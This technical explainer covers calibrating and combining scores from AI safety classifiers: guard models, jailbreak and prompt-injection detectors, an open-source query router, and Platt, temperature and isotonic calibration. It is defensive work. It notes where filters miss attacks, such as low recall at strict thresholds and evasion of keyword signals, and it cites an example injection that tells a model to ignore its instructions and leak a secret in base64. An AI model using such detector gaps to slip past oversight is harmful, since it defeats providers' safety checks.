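# Calibrating classifiers that combine several signals, and sending unfamiliar queries to safe handling

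## Scores, calibrated probabilities and unfamiliar inputs

Companies that offer a language model to the public often screen queries with a classifier, a separate program that gives each query a number, with higher numbers meaning more suspicion. If the number is above some threshold, the service refuses the query, passes it to a weaker model or asks a person to review it. Many of these classifiers are language models that label text safe or unsafe, known as guard models. A service usually has several suspicion scores for each query, on very different scales, and must combine them into one decision. It also receives queries unlike anything in the data its builders used. The methods for handling both problems use a few statistical ideas, most of them older than language models.

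### Three signals from one query

Suppose a user types: "How can I find out where someone lives from a photo of their front door?"

Checking the wording takes the least computation. A rule might look for the pattern "find out where ... lives", which this query matches. Such a lexical signal depends only on words or characters, so it misses paraphrases and flags a novelist's innocent question. An embedding signal compares meanings. An embedding model turns the text into a list of numbers, placed so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, and the system measures how close the query is to stored examples such as "track down a stranger's home address". This signal still works when the wording changes, but neither signal uses the earlier conversation. If the user wrote three messages earlier that an ex-partner had moved away and blocked all contact, the question reads quite differently,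 and only a contextual signal, from a model that processes the whole conversation, can detect that.

*vLLM Semantic Router* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source router that uses all three. The router is a program that decides which of several language models should receive a query. Its keyword rules can match exact patterns, weigh words by how informative they are, or count shared three-letter fragments, which tolerates typing errors. Its embedding rules use the query's similarity to the closest of a set of reference texts. Its jailbreak classifier, which detects prompts written to get around a model's safety training, can be set to read either the latest message or the full history. Reading the full history takes longer but catches more of the attacks that a user spreads over several turns.

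This router's confidence values are not comparable across signals. An exact keyword match gets a confidence of 1.0, whatever share of the matching queries is harmful. An embedding match gets its cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two lists of numbers, and a similarity of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance that the query is harmful. Both values are scores, which must meet a further condition to count as probabilities.

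### Odds, logits and the sigmoid

Probabilities are awkward to add, so much of the arithmetic uses logits instead. The logit of a probability p is the logarithm of its odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99 have logits of 0, 2.2 and 4.6. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), is the inverse and turns any number z into a value between 0 and 1.

Evidence is additive on the logit scale. Suppose 1% of queries are harmful, a logit of −4.6, and a certain word is ten times as common in harmful queries as in harmless ones. Seeing the word adds ln 10, or 2.3, to the logit. The new logit is −2.3, which the sigmoid converts to a probability of about 9% that the query is harmful.

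Guard models also use the sigmoid function. The models examined in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) produce one raw number for a label such as "safe" and another for "unsafe", and the probability of harm is the sigmoid of the second number minus the first. The result always lies between 0 and 1, but measurement is needed to tell whether it matches how often the content is actually harmful.

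### Ranking well

A classifier can be useful even if its scores aren't probabilities, as long as harmful inputs tend to score higher than harmless ones. The usual measure of this is the AUROC, the area under a curve that plots recall (the share of harmful inputs flagged) against the false positive rate (the share of harmless inputs flagged) as the threshold changes. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

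AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including many that no developer would use. For example, at a false positive rate of 20%, a service with a million harmless queries a day would flag 200,000 of them. Developers therefore also set the threshold to give a fixed false positive rate, often 1%, and report recall, the share of harmful queries the classifier catches at that threshold.

The two measures can disagree about which classifier is better. In *From Detection to Decision*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested detectors of prompt injection, which is text that slips unauthorized instructions into an application built on a language model. GPT-5.5, prompted to act as a judge, had the highest AUROC, 0.897, against 0.871 for Jev, a commercial model trained to output probabilities for decisions. Despite these high AUROCs, both missed most of the attacks at a 1% false positive rate,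 and the order reversed, with Jev catching 12.5% and the judge 8.4%.

Scores that cluster at the ends of the scale also reduce recall at low false positive rates. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports on a guard that writes out its reasoning before its verdict, and 99.8% of its scores were at zero or one. This left almost no choice of threshold, and at a 1% false positive rate the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall.

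### Being calibrated

A classifier is calibrated when, among the queries to which it gives probability p, a fraction p are harmful. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) describes calibration in terms of correct predictions, so that of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be right. Calibration is a property of groups of queries. A single query is either harmful or not, so its outcome can't show whether a probability of 30% was accurate.

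A classifier can rank messages well and still be poorly calibrated. A classic example is naive Bayes, a text classification method that treats the words of a message as independent pieces of evidence. Suppose again that the base rate is 1%, and that the words "ignore" and "instructions" are each ten times as common in harmful queries as in harmless ones and always occur together. The second word then adds no information, so the correct probability is still 9%. Naive Bayes adds 2.3 to the logit for each word and arrives at 50%. Messages with the pair still rank above messages without it, but the probability is off by a factor of five. Elkan (2001) notes in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that the ranking from naive Bayes tends to be correct, but its probabilities are usually too close to 0 or 1.

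A reliability diagram shows such errors. The analyst sorts the queries into bins by their stated probability and plots the share of harmful queries in each bin against the bin's average stated probability. If the classifier is calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means the classifier overstated the probability of harm in that range, and a point above it means the classifier understated it.

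The expected calibration error, or ECE, squeezes the diagram into one number. It takes the gap in each bin, ignores its sign, and averages the gaps with each bin weighted by its size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |observed rate in bin b − average stated probability in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of queries in the bin and N is the total. Suppose a classifier scores 100 queries. It gives 80 of them a 0.1 probability of harm, and 4 of those are harmful, a rate of 0.05. It gives the other 20 a probability of 0.9, and 12 of those are harmful, a rate of 0.6. The gaps between probability and rate are 0.05 and 0.3, so the ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.10.

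The ECE also depends on which confidence is binned. Guo and colleagues bin by confidence in whichever label the model chose, and compare that confidence with accuracy. On the same 100 queries, a score of 0.1 becomes 90% confidence in "safe" and a score of 0.9 becomes 90% confidence in "harmful", so all 100 fall into one bin. The classifier is right on 76 of the first group and 12 of the second, 88 in all, and the ECE is |0.88 − 0.90| = 0.02. It is this low because the classifier is underconfident when it chooses "safe" and overconfident when it chooses "harmful", and the two errors offset each other within the bin. Two published ECE figures are therefore comparable only if they use the same version of the definition, and a low ECE may hide poor calibration on the smaller group.

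Even the confidence version shows large errors in practice. Liu, Huang and colleagues measured an ECE of 34.9% for WildGuard, an open guard model, on prompts that carried jailbreak attacks. Its yes-or-no decisions on those prompts were still good, with an F1 score of 92.8%. F1 combines recall with the share of flags that are correct.

Improving the probabilities does not necessarily improve the ranking, either. Lan and colleagues passed the scores of Prompt Guard 2, a small injection detector, through a calibration map, which is a function fitted on labelled data to turn raw scores into probabilities. For the larger of its two versions, ECE fell from 0.821 to 0.571, while AUROC stayed at 0.757 because the map changed the scores but not their order. ECE depends on the mix of inputs as well as the classifier, and both values are very high partly because 88.2% of the test examples were attacks,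 far more than ordinary traffic would contain.

### What a probability is good for

A calibrated probability lets an operator work out the threshold from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let c_FA be the cost of a false alarm and c_miss the cost of letting a harmful query through, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging a query with probability p of harm costs (1 − p) × c_FA on average, and letting it through costs p × c_miss. Flagging is cheaper when

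p > c_FA / (c_FA + c_miss)

The rule goes back to Elkan's paper. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, as in Lan and colleagues' illustration, the threshold is 1/101, just under 1%. Now take 1,000 queries, each with a 3% chance of being harmful. Flagging them all produces 970 false alarms, while letting them all through produces 30 misses, which are as bad as 3,000 false alarms. The service should therefore flag every query, even though each is almost certainly harmless. Elkan gives the example of a bank that declines a large card payment even though it is most likely legitimate.

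An inaccurate probability can produce the wrong decision. If the classifier reports 0.5% for those 1,000 queries instead of 3%, the rule lets them through, and the resulting loss is 2,030 higher than necessary. Reporting 95% instead of 97.5% is an equally large error, but it would not change the decision. Sood (2025) argues in *Calibration Where It Counts* that reliability matters most near the threshold, where a small bias can change the decision.

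Detectors do make errors of this kind. In Lan and colleagues' test, the attacks that the larger Prompt Guard model missed had an average raw probability of attack of 0.0107, barely above the 1% threshold. A few missed attacks with scores near 0.5 would raise that average, so most of them probably scored below 1% and would have passed even with this cautious threshold.

An operator with uncalibrated scores can still search for a good threshold directly on labelled data, as Elkan advises for naive Bayes. This only requires the scores to rank examples reasonably well. The operator has to repeat the search whenever the costs change, whereas with calibrated probabilities they only need to recompute a fraction to get the new threshold.

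### When the queries change

Both routes rely on future queries resembling the labelled ones. A distribution shift is any difference between the data used for fitting and the data seen in use. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, classifies these shifts by which part of the data changes. Below, x is the input and y is its label, harmful or harmless.

Under covariate shift, new kinds of input arrive, so p(x) changes, but the correct label for any given input stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. For a chatbot, the shift might come from many new users writing in Swahili, or from attackers who encode their requests. The classifier had no data from which to learn the correct labels for these new inputs.

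Label shift is a change in the share of harmful inputs, p(y), while harmful queries and harmless queries each look the same as before. It is the mildest of these changes because it can be corrected exactly. If the harmful share rises from 1% to 10%, every logit should go up by 2.4, the difference between the logits of the two shares. A query whose correct probability of being harmful was 9% now has a correct probability of 53%. The ranking of queries stays the same, so AUROC can't be used to detect the shift. Elkan proves the general formula for the correction, but it requires the new share, which an operator may not know during an attack.

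Concept shift is a change in the relation between input and label, p(y | x). For example, a provider might revise its policy to forbid a question about a chemical that it previously allowed. This kind of shift can't be detected from the text of the queries, only from new labels.

Real traffic can shift in all of these ways at once. For example, a new jailbreak technique that spreads through a forum brings unfamiliar text and raises the share of attacks.

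### Harmful, or merely unfamiliar

Even a good classifier often doesn't give scores near 50% on unfamiliar inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) explains why. A classifier trained to tell cats from dogs isn't trained to detect inputs that are neither, so it can label an airplane "dog" with high confidence if the airplane happens to have the features that distinguish dogs from cats.

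They distinguish uncertainty about the label from uncertainty about where the input came from. An input from a different population than the reference data is called out-of-distribution, or OOD. Either uncertainty can be high while the other is low. Our user's question about the front door is a familiar kind of query but still hard to judge, since a stalker or a delivery driver could have typed it, and 50% may be the right estimate of the chance of harm. A request in an invented cipher might get a 0.5% chance of harm only because none of the features the classifier relies on are present. That estimate can't be trusted, because calibration applies only to queries like those in the labelled data, and this one is unlike them. An unfamiliar query isn't necessarily harmful either, as most people who write in a rare dialect want help with something ordinary.

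Harmfulness and unfamiliarity therefore need separate measurements, and it is risky to measure unfamiliarity using the harm classifier's internal features. Li and colleagues trained an image network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to distinguish cats from dogs, so the two overlapped heavily in its internal features. A standard measure of distance from the training data, computed on those features, separated the dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

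## Combining keyword, embedding and context scores: an open-source query router

The vLLM Semantic Router combines its signals using rules that an operator writes by hand. vLLM is an open-source project for running language models. Its router originally sorted queries into 14 fixed categories, which *Signal-Decision Driven Architecture* (2025) replaced with signals that an operator can join with AND and OR. Liu and colleagues describe the resulting system in their 2026 paper.

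### Signals and rules

The router has thirteen types of signal. Four (keywords, language, length and the user's access rights) take under a millisecond. The other nine need a neural network and typically take 15 to 60 milliseconds. They include the query's similarity to reference texts, its subject, its difficulty, and whether it contains a jailbreak attempt or personal information. The router runs the signals in parallel and skips any that no rule uses, so the total time is roughly that of the slowest signal in use.

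Each signal outputs whether it matched and a confidence between 0 and 1. The router can detect jailbreaks in two ways. The first is a trained classifier, which matches when its score reaches a threshold the operator sets, such as 0.65 for a public chatbot or 0.9 for an internal tool. The second compares a message with stored examples of jailbreaks and harmless queries. It takes the similarity to the closest jailbreak, subtracts the similarity to the closest harmless query, and matches if the difference is at least 0.10. For example, similarities of 0.70 and 0.45 give a difference of 0.25, so the message matches. The operator can also have the router compute this difference for every user message in the conversation and keep the highest, so that an attack from three turns earlier still counts.

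A rule combines the yes-or-no results with AND, OR and NOT. An operator might apply a strict jailbreak threshold only to queries about economics, or block a query if either jailbreak method matches. Liu and colleagues prove that such rules can express any policy that depends only on these results. But the results don't show how close a score was to its threshold. With an embedding threshold of 0.75, similarities of 0.74 and 0.10 both count as "no". Three scores just below their thresholds therefore have the same effect as three scores far below them.

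Several rules may match the same query. By default the router follows the rule with the highest priority, which the operator assigns, but it can also follow the one with the highest confidence. *Conflict-Free Policy Languages for Probabilistic ML Predicates* (2026), a study of rule languages like the router's, argues that detecting conflicts between classifier signals requires knowledge of the traffic that is generally unavailable. For embedding signals, it proposes replacing separate thresholds with a softmax, which turns the similarities into shares that add up to 1, so that two competing signals can't both match. The shares add up to 1 even for a query that resembles none of the examples, so they aren't probabilities of harm.

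### A confidence that is not a probability

The router computes the confidence of a matching rule as

confidence = (c_1 + c_2 + ... + c_k) / k

where c_1 to c_k are the confidences of the k conditions that the query satisfied. An embedding condition contributes its cosine similarity. Heuristic signals, such as keywords, and yes-or-no classifiers contribute 1.0. (Elsewhere the paper gives some keyword matches a graded confidence, so the two descriptions don't quite agree.)

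As the first section explained, these inputs aren't probabilities. Averaging them doesn't produce a probability either, because the formula isn't fitted to labelled queries. The formula also discards information, because a yes-or-no jailbreak classifier with a threshold of 0.65 contributes 1.0 whether it scored the query 0.66 or 0.99.

The confidence can fall as evidence accumulates. Suppose a rule matches if a keyword is present OR the embedding similarity is at least 0.75. A query with only the keyword gets a confidence of 1.0, but one that also has a similarity of 0.80 gets 0.90, because the similarity lowers the average.

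Liu and colleagues also describe a fuzzy-logic alternative, which takes the lowest confidence for AND and the highest for OR. Both queries in the last example then get 1.0, and an AND rule whose conditions have confidences of 0.95, 0.88 and 0.72 gets 0.72. This is more consistent, but the inputs are still similarity scores and values of 1.0, so the output is no closer to a probability.

The router's formula may be good enough for choosing between rules, since it only has to rank them sensibly. The paper reports speed measurements and functional tests, and describes large-scale tests of routing quality as still in preparation. An operator might wrongly treat the router's score as a probability and apply the cost-based threshold from Elkan's rule to it.

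vLLM (2026) added weighted sums in version 0.3 of the router, released in June. The operator writes the weights into a configuration file, together with thresholds that divide the total into bands. In the announcement's example, the difficulty of a support request is 0.18 times its similarity to technical support topics, plus 0.18 if the text is very long. A total of up to 0.20 puts the request in the "fast" band, and 0.45 or more puts it in the "escalated" band. But the two inputs add up to at most 0.36, so no request could ever reach the second band. The example is probably cut down from a longer configuration, but hand-set weights and thresholds make this kind of mistake easy, and without labelled data an operator may not notice it.

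Equal weights can also let one signal dominate the ranking. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) scores documents for hidden instructions with 0.5 × (pattern match) + 0.5 × (highest cosine similarity). The pattern match is 1 if any of ten text patterns matches and 0 otherwise, and the similarity compares the document with eight handwritten attack sentences. If similarities lie between 0 and 1, a document that matches a pattern scores at least 0.5 and one that matches none scores at most 0.5. Similarity therefore only affects the order within each group, and a close paraphrase of an attack that matches no pattern can't outrank a harmless document that matches one.

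A different improvised confidence uses the gap between the two best matches. Abbas, Ouzzani and colleagues (2026), in *Fanar-Sadiq*, describe a question-answering service about Islam that sorts queries into nine types, such as legal rulings, inheritance calculations and prayer times. A language model picks the type and states its confidence. If that confidence is below 0.5, or the output is malformed, the service compares the query's embedding with stored examples of each type instead, and computes

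confidence = (sim_1 − sim_2) / 2 + 0.5

where sim_1 and sim_2 are the two highest similarities. Similarities of 0.80 and 0.70 give a confidence of 0.55, but so do similarities of 0.35 and 0.25. The first query is close to a known type and the second isn't close to any, yet the formula treats them alike because it uses only the gap. The result also can't be below 0.5, as sim_1 is never smaller than sim_2, so applying the 0.5 cutoff to this confidence as well would reject nothing.

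The full service picked the right type for 90.1% of 705 real queries, against 89.3% for GPT-5 and 89.7% for Gemini without examples. Its lead over Gemini is about three queries. Accuracy measures only whether the chosen type was right, so these results are not evidence that either confidence value is calibrated.

### Learning the weights from labelled queries

Logistic regression also computes a weighted sum, but it fits the weights to labelled queries and treats the sum as a logit:

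z = b + w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + w_3 s_3, and p = σ(z)

Here s_1 to s_3 are the lexical, embedding and contextual scores, w_1 to w_3 are their weights, and b is a constant. Raising a score from 0 to 1 adds its weight to the logit.

Take two invented queries. In query A, a novelist asks how a character might "find out where someone lives", which matches a keyword rule. In query B, a user who wrote earlier that an ex-partner had blocked all contact asks which street a photo shows, and no keyword matches. Suppose fitting gave b = −4 and weights of 1.2, 3 and 4. Then

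z_A = −4 + 1.2 × 1.0 + 3 × 0.62 + 4 × 0.30 = 0.26

z_B = −4 + 1.2 × 0 + 3 × 0.62 + 4 × 0.90 = 1.46

| Query | Lexical | Embedding | Context | Plain average | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| B | 0 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.81 |

The plain average ranks the novelist's query as more suspicious, and logistic regression reverses the order. The router's formula would score the two queries equally if a rule matched on any of the three signals, with thresholds of 0.6 for the embedding and 0.5 for a yes-or-no context classifier. Each query would then have one confidence of 1.0 and one of 0.62, for an average of 0.81.

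Each weight determines how much a change in its score multiplies the odds of harm. With all scores at zero, the probability of harm is σ(−4), or 1.8%. A keyword match multiplies the odds by e^1.2, about 3.3, and the rise in the context score from 0.30 to 0.90 multiplies them by e^2.4, about 11. The weights aren't directly comparable because the scores have different ranges. If similarities only vary between 0.4 and 0.8 in practice, the embedding signal can change the logit by at most 1.2, the same as a keyword match, even though its weight is larger.

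To fit b and the weights, the developer minimizes the log loss over N labelled queries:

loss = −(1/N) Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

where y is 1 for a harmful query and 0 for a harmless one. With a probability of 0.81, query B costs 0.21 if it turns out to be harmful and 1.67 if it is harmless, so confident mistakes are expensive. The slope of the loss with respect to each weight w_i is the average of (p − y) × s_i. If B is harmful, p − y is −0.19, which pushes the context weight up in proportion to 0.19 × 0.90. B has no effect on the keyword weight, because its keyword score is zero.

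At the minimum, all of these slopes are zero. For the constant b, this means that the average predicted probability equals the share of harmful queries in the training data. For a keyword signal that is either 0 or 1, the same is true among the queries that contain the keyword, though this second match is only approximate if the software penalizes large weights, as it often does. The router's average has no such link to the data. The fitted probabilities can still be off within particular ranges of p, for example if harm rises steeply only above a similarity of 0.8. The next section covers methods for correcting this, including Platt scaling (logistic regression on a single score) and isotonic regression.

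Labelled collections often contain a far higher share of attacks than real traffic does. If half the training queries are harmful but only 1% of real queries are, the operator should subtract 4.6 from b, which is the label shift correction from the first section. If a signal is already a probability, its logit is often the better input, because probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 are almost equal but their logits are 2.3 apart. Anthropic's jailbreak filter, covered in a later section, adds weighted logits from two classifiers.

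### Scores from data the classifiers have not seen

Developers need to fit these weights on queries that the underlying classifiers did not train on. A classifier is usually more accurate on its own training data than on new data, so a combiner fitted on scores from that training data gives the classifier too much weight.

Suppose a context classifier labels queries as harmful or harmless, and is right on 99% of its training queries but only 85% of new ones, with the same accuracy for both classes. A combiner fitted on the training scores adds ln(99/1), or 4.6, to the logit when the classifier labels a query harmful, but for new queries it should add only ln(85/15), or 1.7. If 1% of new queries are harmful, the combiner gives a query with that label a 50% chance of being harmful, when the true figure is about 5%.

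In 1992 David Wolpert proposed a remedy called stacked generalization, now usually shortened to stacking. The developer divides the labelled queries into, say, five parts, trains the base classifier on four of them and scores the fifth. After five rounds, each leaving out a different part, every query has a score from a classifier that wasn't trained on it. The developer fits the combiner on these scores, then retrains the base classifier on all the data for actual use. Near-copies of a query, and messages from the same conversation, should stay in the same part, because otherwise the classifier is in effect scoring queries it was trained on.

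Embedding signals have the same problem even when no model is trained. If a labelled attack is also one of the stored examples, it matches itself with a similarity of exactly 1.0. New attacks will rarely score that high. The developer has to leave each query out of the example list while scoring it, or the embedding weight will be too high.

### Correlated signals

Two signals may pick up the same evidence. For example, a keyword rule for "find out where ... lives" and a stored example such as "track down a stranger's home address" will often respond to the same queries. Naive Bayes counts such evidence twice, as the example in the first section showed. Logistic regression mostly avoids this by fitting the weights jointly. If two signals always occur together and the pair is ten times as common in harmful queries, their weights add up to about 2.3, the natural log of 10, and the resulting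 probability is correct.

But any split of the 2.3 between them fits the data equally well, and a penalty on large weights leads to an even split of 1.15 each. The split makes no difference until one signal appears without the other, for example because attackers start to avoid the keyword. The embedding signal alone then raises the probability from 1% to only 3%, although it might have justified 9%. A combiner can therefore lose accuracy when the correlations between signals change, even if one of the signals still works as well as before.

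Liu and colleagues suggest finding redundant signals with conditional mutual information, which measures how much information about the choice of model one signal adds to what another already provides. An operator could save time by switching off signals that add almost nothing. With a fitted combiner, a simpler test is to leave the signal out, refit, and compare the log loss on held-out queries. Neither test measures a redundant signal's value as a backup when attackers learn to evade the other one.

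### Interactions, missing scores and trees

In the model above, a keyword match adds 1.2 to the logit regardless of context. But the word "kill" is harmless in a conversation about stopping computer processes and worrying in one about a neighbour. A developer can account for this by adding the term w × s_lexical × s_context to the logit. With a keyword weight of 0.2 and w = 3, a match adds 0.5 to the logit when the context score is 0.1, and 2.9 when it is 0.9.

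Hand-written scores can also include interactions between signals. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, built a rule-based score for prompt injection in which an attempt to override earlier instructions adds 3.6 points and a sign of evasion, such as a request for encoded output, adds 2.8. If both occur, the score rises by another 2.0. A prompt that tells the model to ignore its instructions and send a secret word in base64 therefore scores 8.4. A research or classroom setting can lower the score by 1.2 points, but only if the prompt contains no sign of override, evasion or harm.

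The same value of a signal can have opposite meanings for different queries. *Anchored Confabulation* (Lathkar, 2026) describes a router that decides whether a question needs a more resource-intensive document search. Low confidence in the first answer was a reason to search on simple factual questions, but high confidence was the warning sign on questions that take several steps of reasoning, because the model tended to be most confident when it was wrong. The product of confidence and the predicted number of steps was the most important input to the router, which was trained on only 200 labelled questions. The evidence is weak, however, as it comes from a single-author preprint that describes the router as a gradient-boosted classifier in one place and a logistic regression in another, and the two treat interactions between inputs very differently.

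Scores can also be missing, for example because a classifier timed out or there is no earlier conversation to read. Entering a zero is risky because it counts as evidence of harmlessness. With a zero for its context score, query B would drop from 81% to 11%. It is better to add an input that is 1 when the score is missing and 0 otherwise, with its own fitted weight, or to fit a separate model for each combination of available signals. Three signals have only seven such combinations. The router's rules have a similar weakness, because the paper defines a condition as true only if there is a matching result. "NOT jailbreak" is therefore also true when the jailbreak detector returned nothing.

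Tree-based combiners can automatically handle missing scores and cases where the effect of one score depends on another. The most common method, gradient boosting, adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. A tree can split on the context score first and then use the keyword score differently in each branch. Many implementations also learn which branch to take when a score is missing.

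Trees need more data than logistic regression. Suppose an operator has 200 labelled queries, of which 20 are harmful. A tree with three levels of splits has eight end points, so it estimates the probability at each one from an average of 2.5 harmful queries. Logistic regression with three signals estimates only four numbers, and uses all 200 queries for each. With three signals and a few hundred labels, logistic regression plus one or two product terms is probably the safer choice. Trees become more attractive with a dozen signals and thousands of harmful examples, especially if nobody knows beforehand which interactions matter. There is no fixed cutoff, so the developer should compare the log loss of both on held-out queries, preferably from a later period than the training data.

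### How much combining helps

Akinrele and Gowda compared single signals with several combinations. They trained their detectors on 694 prompts, then tested them on prompts from the same sources and on three collections from other sources. They averaged the results over three random splits of the training pool. The table gives results for the training sources and for one of the three other collections, which mixes 384 harmful prompts with 384 ordinary instructions. RoBERTa is a small language model that they fine-tuned as a classifier.

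| Detector | AUROC, familiar sources | AUROC, new sources | Recall at 1% false positives, new sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 0.90 | 0.67 | 11% |
| Word frequencies + keyword flags | 0.92 | 0.74 | 11% |
| Embeddings | 0.93 | 0.83 | 19% |
| Embeddings + learned fusion | 0.93 | 0.80 | 2% |
| RoBERTa | 0.98 | 0.87 | 44% |
| RoBERTa + rule-based score | 0.98 | 0.87 | 46% |

The best single signal did almost as well as the best combination. Adding the rule-based score to RoBERTa through a logistic regression raised recall by two percentage points, which is less than the variation between the three splits. Replacing word frequencies with embeddings, or embeddings with RoBERTa, made a much larger difference.

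The learned fusion kept the embedding classifier's score for clear cases and used a small learned model to re-score only the uncertain ones. On the new sources, this raised macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for attacks and for harmless prompts, from 0.72 with embeddings alone to 0.74. But recall at a 1% false positive rate, the measure that matters most for a filter with few false alarms, fell from 19% to 2%. This is probably because the new scores are on a different scale from the ones it kept, so some uncertain harmless prompts rank above clear attacks.

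Keyword flags reduced performance most on a collection designed to defeat them. Its harmless half comes from NotInject, a set of innocent prompts containing words typical of attacks, such as "ignore". Word frequencies alone had an AUROC of 0.92 on this collection and caught 23% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate. Adding the flags lowered AUROC to 0.78 and recall to 1%, although they had improved AUROC on the familiar sources. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), which tested extra detectors in an open-source injection filter, also found that one of them raised the false positive rate on NotInject.

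These flags received weight because they were useful in the training data, which did not include harmless prompts full of attack vocabulary. Adding labelled examples of such prompts would probably have lowered the weights.

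## Turning scores into probabilities: eighteen guard models

A calibration map converts a suspicion score, from either one guard model or a fitted combination, into a probability. *Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, compares three common maps (Platt scaling, temperature scaling and isotonic regression) on 18 guard models. The models come from four families: IBM's Granite Guardian, Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma, and GuardReasoner, whose models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

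Across 10 benchmarks of harmful content, the guards' ECE ranged from 6% to 28% before calibration and was below 2.5% in most cases afterwards. The uncalibrated values are typical of guard models. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports average ECEs of 9.5% for Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) and 25.8% for Granite Guardian 3.0 (2 billion). Larger models aren't reliably better, as ShieldGemma had an ECE of 16% with 27 billion parameters and 12% with 9 billion.

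The ICML paper uses the probabilities to save computation in a cascade, where a small guard checks every input and passes only the uncertain ones to a larger guard. A cascade from a 2B to an 8B guard came within one percentage point of the 8B guard's accuracy and used 55% less computation. If the small guard uses a quarter as much computation per input as the large one, and passes on a share d of inputs, the cascade uses 0.25 + d times as much as the large guard alone. A saving of 55% then means d = 0.20, so the small guard would classify about 80% of inputs by itself.

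### Platt scaling

Platt (1999) designed his method for support vector machines, an older type of classifier whose raw output can be any number. It fits the curve

p = σ(a s + b)

where s is the score, a sets how steeply the probability rises and b shifts the curve left or right. This is logistic regression with a single input.

The developer first collects labelled queries that the guard was not trained on, for the same reason that a combiner needs them. *CorrectGuard* (2026), which estimates whether a guard's verdict is right, reserves 25% of its source data for this step. The developer then scores the queries and finds the a and b that minimize the log loss.

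Platt changed one detail of ordinary logistic regression. If every harmful query in the sample happens to score higher than every harmless one, the loss keeps falling as a grows, and the curve turns into a jump from 0 to 1. To prevent this, he replaced the labels 1 and 0 with slightly milder targets:

harmful: (N₊ + 1) / (N₊ + 2), harmless: 1 / (N₋ + 2)

Here N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of harmful and harmless queries. With four of each, the targets are 0.83 and 0.17. With 30 harmful and 970 harmless queries, they are 0.97 and 0.001, so the smoothing matters less as the sample grows. *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines* (Lin, Lin and Weng) later gave a fitting algorithm that is guaranteed to converge and avoids numerical problems.

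For eight queries with scores from 1 to 8 and labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, the fit gives a = 0.27 and b = −1.2, and the probabilities rise smoothly from 0.28 to 0.72. Without the smoothed targets they would range from 0.18 to 0.82, which is too confident for a fit to only eight labels.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides the logit z by a single fitted number, the temperature T:

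p = σ(z / T)

A temperature above 1 moves every probability towards 50%. *Safety-Flag* (2026) fitted temperatures of 5.7 to 8.1 for four general-purpose language models acting as content moderators. At a temperature of 6, a raw probability of 99% becomes 68%, so these models were badly overconfident. On held-out data, the correction reduced their ECEs from 12.5–19.8% to 3.5–5.1%. It also helps models that start out well calibrated, reducing the ECE of the label-only guard in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* from 4.3% to 1.5%.

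As *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) points out, temperature scaling is Platt scaling with the constant b fixed at zero. A raw probability of 50% therefore stays at 50% whatever the temperature. If only 10% of the queries with that score are harmful, no temperature can correct the error, but Platt scaling can correct it with b = −2.2. The label shift correction from the first section is also a change in b, so temperature scaling can't adapt a guard from a benchmark that is half attacks to traffic that is 1% attacks.

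*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) shows how much the missing constant can matter. The paper calibrates the verbalized confidence of 11 small models. For one of them, Gemma3-1B, temperature scaling reduced the ECE on the question set ARC from 0.687 to 0.262, and Platt scaling reduced it to 0.030. Several models gave very high confidence although their accuracy was close to chance, and a temperature can't lower confidence below 50%. If a model is right a quarter of the time and its confidence is always 50%, an error of 0.25 remains.

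The same limit may explain a result in *Guarding the Meaning* (2025). The ShieldGemma models began with ECEs above 0.48, and temperature scaling removed only 20% to 34% of the error. The fitted temperature was 5.0, the highest value the search allowed. The paper attributes this to persistent overconfidence, but a missing constant could have the same effect. The cap may also have been too low, since all four temperatures in *Safety-Flag* were above 5.

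### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability of harm never falls as the score rises. It finds the sequence closest to the labels in squared error among all those that meet this condition. The usual algorithm, pooling adjacent violators, goes through the labels in order of score. Whenever a value is higher than the one after it, the algorithm replaces both with their average, then checks whether the new value is lower than the one before it.

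On the eight labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1 it proceeds as follows:

1. The first three values, 0, 0 and 1, are already in order.
2. The fourth value, 0, is lower than the third, so the two form a block with the average 0.5.
3. The fifth and sixth values are both 1, which is in order.
4. The seventh value, 0, is lower than the sixth, so these two also average 0.5. But that is lower than the fifth value, so the block takes in the fifth value too, and its average becomes 2/3.
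5. The eighth value, 1, is higher than 2/3 and stays as it is.

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
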